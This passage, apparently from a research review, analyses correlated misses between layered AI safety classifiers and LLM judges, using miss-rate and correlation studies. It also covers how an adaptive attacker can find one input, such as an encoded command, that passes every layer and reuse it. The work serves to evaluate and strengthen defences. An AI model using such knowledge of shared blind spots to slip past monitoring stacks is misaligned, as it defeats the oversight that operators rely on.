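Two classifiers can miss the same violations because they share a model, training data or a design, or because some violations are harder to recognise than others. For example, 80 of 100 violations might be so obvious that no classifier misses them, while each of two classifiers has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 20, independently of the other classifier. On average, each classifier then misses 10 of the 100 violations, and both miss 5. Multiplying their 10% miss rates would predict that both miss only 1.

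These classifiers have nothing in common, but their joint miss rate is close to the 5.2% that Yang measured for two Claude models. A pair's miss rates therefore can't show which explanation is right. Yang traces the argument to a 1985 paper by Eckhardt and Lee on separately developed versions of a program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review later research in *Modelling software design diversity*. They report clear evidence that using several different versions makes a system more reliable than using one, but no agreement on how much, and they note that any particular system is difficult to evaluate.

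To separate the two causes, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the pair they are studying. The studies used different ones, and the shares they attribute to difficulty vary widely:

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share attributed to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Errors of the other layers | 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond the product |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | How often the chatbot complied without safeguards | 71% of the average correlation |
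| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Llama 2 7B | The same | 34% of the average correlation |
| Kohli | Disagreement among human annotators | 7% of the accuracy lost compared with independent judges |

The last column measures different things in different rows, which probably explains much of the variation. Kohli measured difficulty for people, and language models may struggle with other cases. Yang's estimates were higher when difficulty was measured using only other language models than when the rules were used too. With only language models as the measure, a case counts as difficult if most of them fail on it, even if they fail because of similar training. So a high share doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, and Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true split.

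Yang also tested whether judges share a weakness in detecting disguised commands, such as encoded ones. If they did, they should miss these commands together more often than other actions of similar difficulty. They missed them together less often, but the evidence is thin because there were at most three joint misses among the disguised commands.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how easy it is to misread a correlation. Among 15 pairs of safeguards, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when they repeated the test on Vicuna without any safeguard, the correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. So most of the correlation between safeguards came from Vicuna complying with some harmful requests more readily than others. The six other pairs, which included a guard model, had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but this is little evidence of diversity. The guard let through only about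 3% of the requests, while most of the other safeguards let through about three quarters. With rates that far apart, φ can't be much above 0.1 even if the other safeguard lets through every request the guard does.

Which layer to add next depends on why the existing classifiers miss the same violations. If they share a model, replacing one model should help, as it did in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. If the violations are hard for every language model, another language model of similar quality will add little, whichever company made it. A layer that works differently, or has information the others lack, is then more promising because it may miss different violations. This would also explain why the judges worked better when paired with Yang's rules than with another judge.

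### An adversary who adapts

All of these miss rates describe a fixed collection of cases. If an agent's ordinary mistakes resemble Yang's test cases, about 1.3% of the dangerous ones will get past the rules and Claude Opus. But an attacker can search for an input that gets past every layer and, after finding one, send it repeatedly with a success rate close to 100%. A low φ shows that both classifiers miss few of the same test cases, but an attacker needs only one such case. In Eslamimehr's bound, γ is a small fraction for ordinary traffic and could approach 1 for an attacker who has found what disables the whole stack.

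Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that a test could answer:

- Can the same harmful requests get past each layer, if the attacker can reword them for each one?
- Does the same wording get past both layers?
- How often does an attacker get past the assembled stack?

The formula for the joint miss rate depends on whether the same wording defeats multiple layers, but the reported correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 measure whether the layers are vulnerable to the same requests. Two layers can be vulnerable to the same requests even if each would catch the wording that defeats the other. Neither kind of overlap determines how hard it is to defeat the whole stack. An attack must get a single input past every layer, which may be much harder than defeating them separately, but a layer can also change the input that later layers receive.

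They add that reliability engineering assumes a fixed, though unknown, distribution of demands on a system. An attacker who can see what the layers have in common changes that distribution. They recommend always reporting which adversary a correlation was measured against, and treating a result from a weak adversary as an upper bound on the stack's diversity. Yang's study did not include an adaptive adversary, and Yang warns against treating an n_mult near 2 as evidence of protection from one.

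*When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post, argues that many weak layers are likely to fail together against a very capable opponent, such as a state or a superhuman AI, and that extra layers make it harder to reason about the defences as a whole. But it accepts that layers could still be very useful if developers can make them less correlated.

### When a correlated layer is worth adding

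Correlation reduces the benefit of another layer without removing it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer reduces the joint miss rate whenever it catches anything the first one misses. In Yang's data, Claude Opus alone missed 59 dangerous actions. Claude Haiku caught 30 of these, about half, even though its errors were correlated with Opus's. An independent layer with the same miss rate would have caught about 53.

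*SynthAVE* (2026) found something similar for judges that check product data in online shops. Its 21 judge configurations made such correlated errors that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes by Kohli's formula. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family was more useful than adding a new prompt within the same family.

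Adding a second classifier whose misses are correlated with the first's is worthwhile if the extra violations it catches outweigh the harmless messages it wrongly blocks. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages are violations, and that the second classifier would wrongly block another 1% of harmless messages, which is 990. If the two classifiers behave like Haiku and Opus, misses fall from about 105 to 52, with about 19 needless blocks for each extra violation caught. If their misses were independent, there would be about 11. An operator who considers a missed violation 100 times as bad as a needless block should add the classifier in either case.

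Before adding another classifier, the operator should check whether lowering the first classifier's threshold would achieve the same result. The operator should compare the stack with the single classifier at the same overall false-alarm rate, because a stack can look better simply by blocking more messages.

The system also doesn't have to block whenever a single classifier flags a message. Take three independent classifiers that each miss 10% of violations and flag 1% of harmless messages:

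| Block if flagged by | Violations missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Developers can use labelled cases to choose the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. Chan, Gashi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-“sub”optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk* that when the labelled sample is limited, the rule that looks best may not be. In their tests on diagnosing pneumonia and finding defects in concrete, smoothed versions of the combined classifiers consistently had the lowest risk.

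The most direct way to decide whether to add a layer is to run the current stack on labelled violations, collect the ones it misses, and count how many the new layer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses models that check software written by other models, recommends measuring the correlation between the models' mistakes separately for each type of fault. For example, a checker may share the code-writing model's mistakes about access rights but be independent of it on memory errors. The paper also recommends repeating the measurement after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning.

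A classifier's miss rate can change substantially with a new model version. In Yang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions in one run and 38 in another, while Sonnet 5 missed 95. The way a test is run matters too, since the same two runs of Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 76 and 6 of 379 harmless actions. The general pattern of correlations stayed the same throughout, but if an operator had set up a stack around either of Sonnet 4.6's miss rates, Sonnet 5's would have been at least 2.5 times as high.
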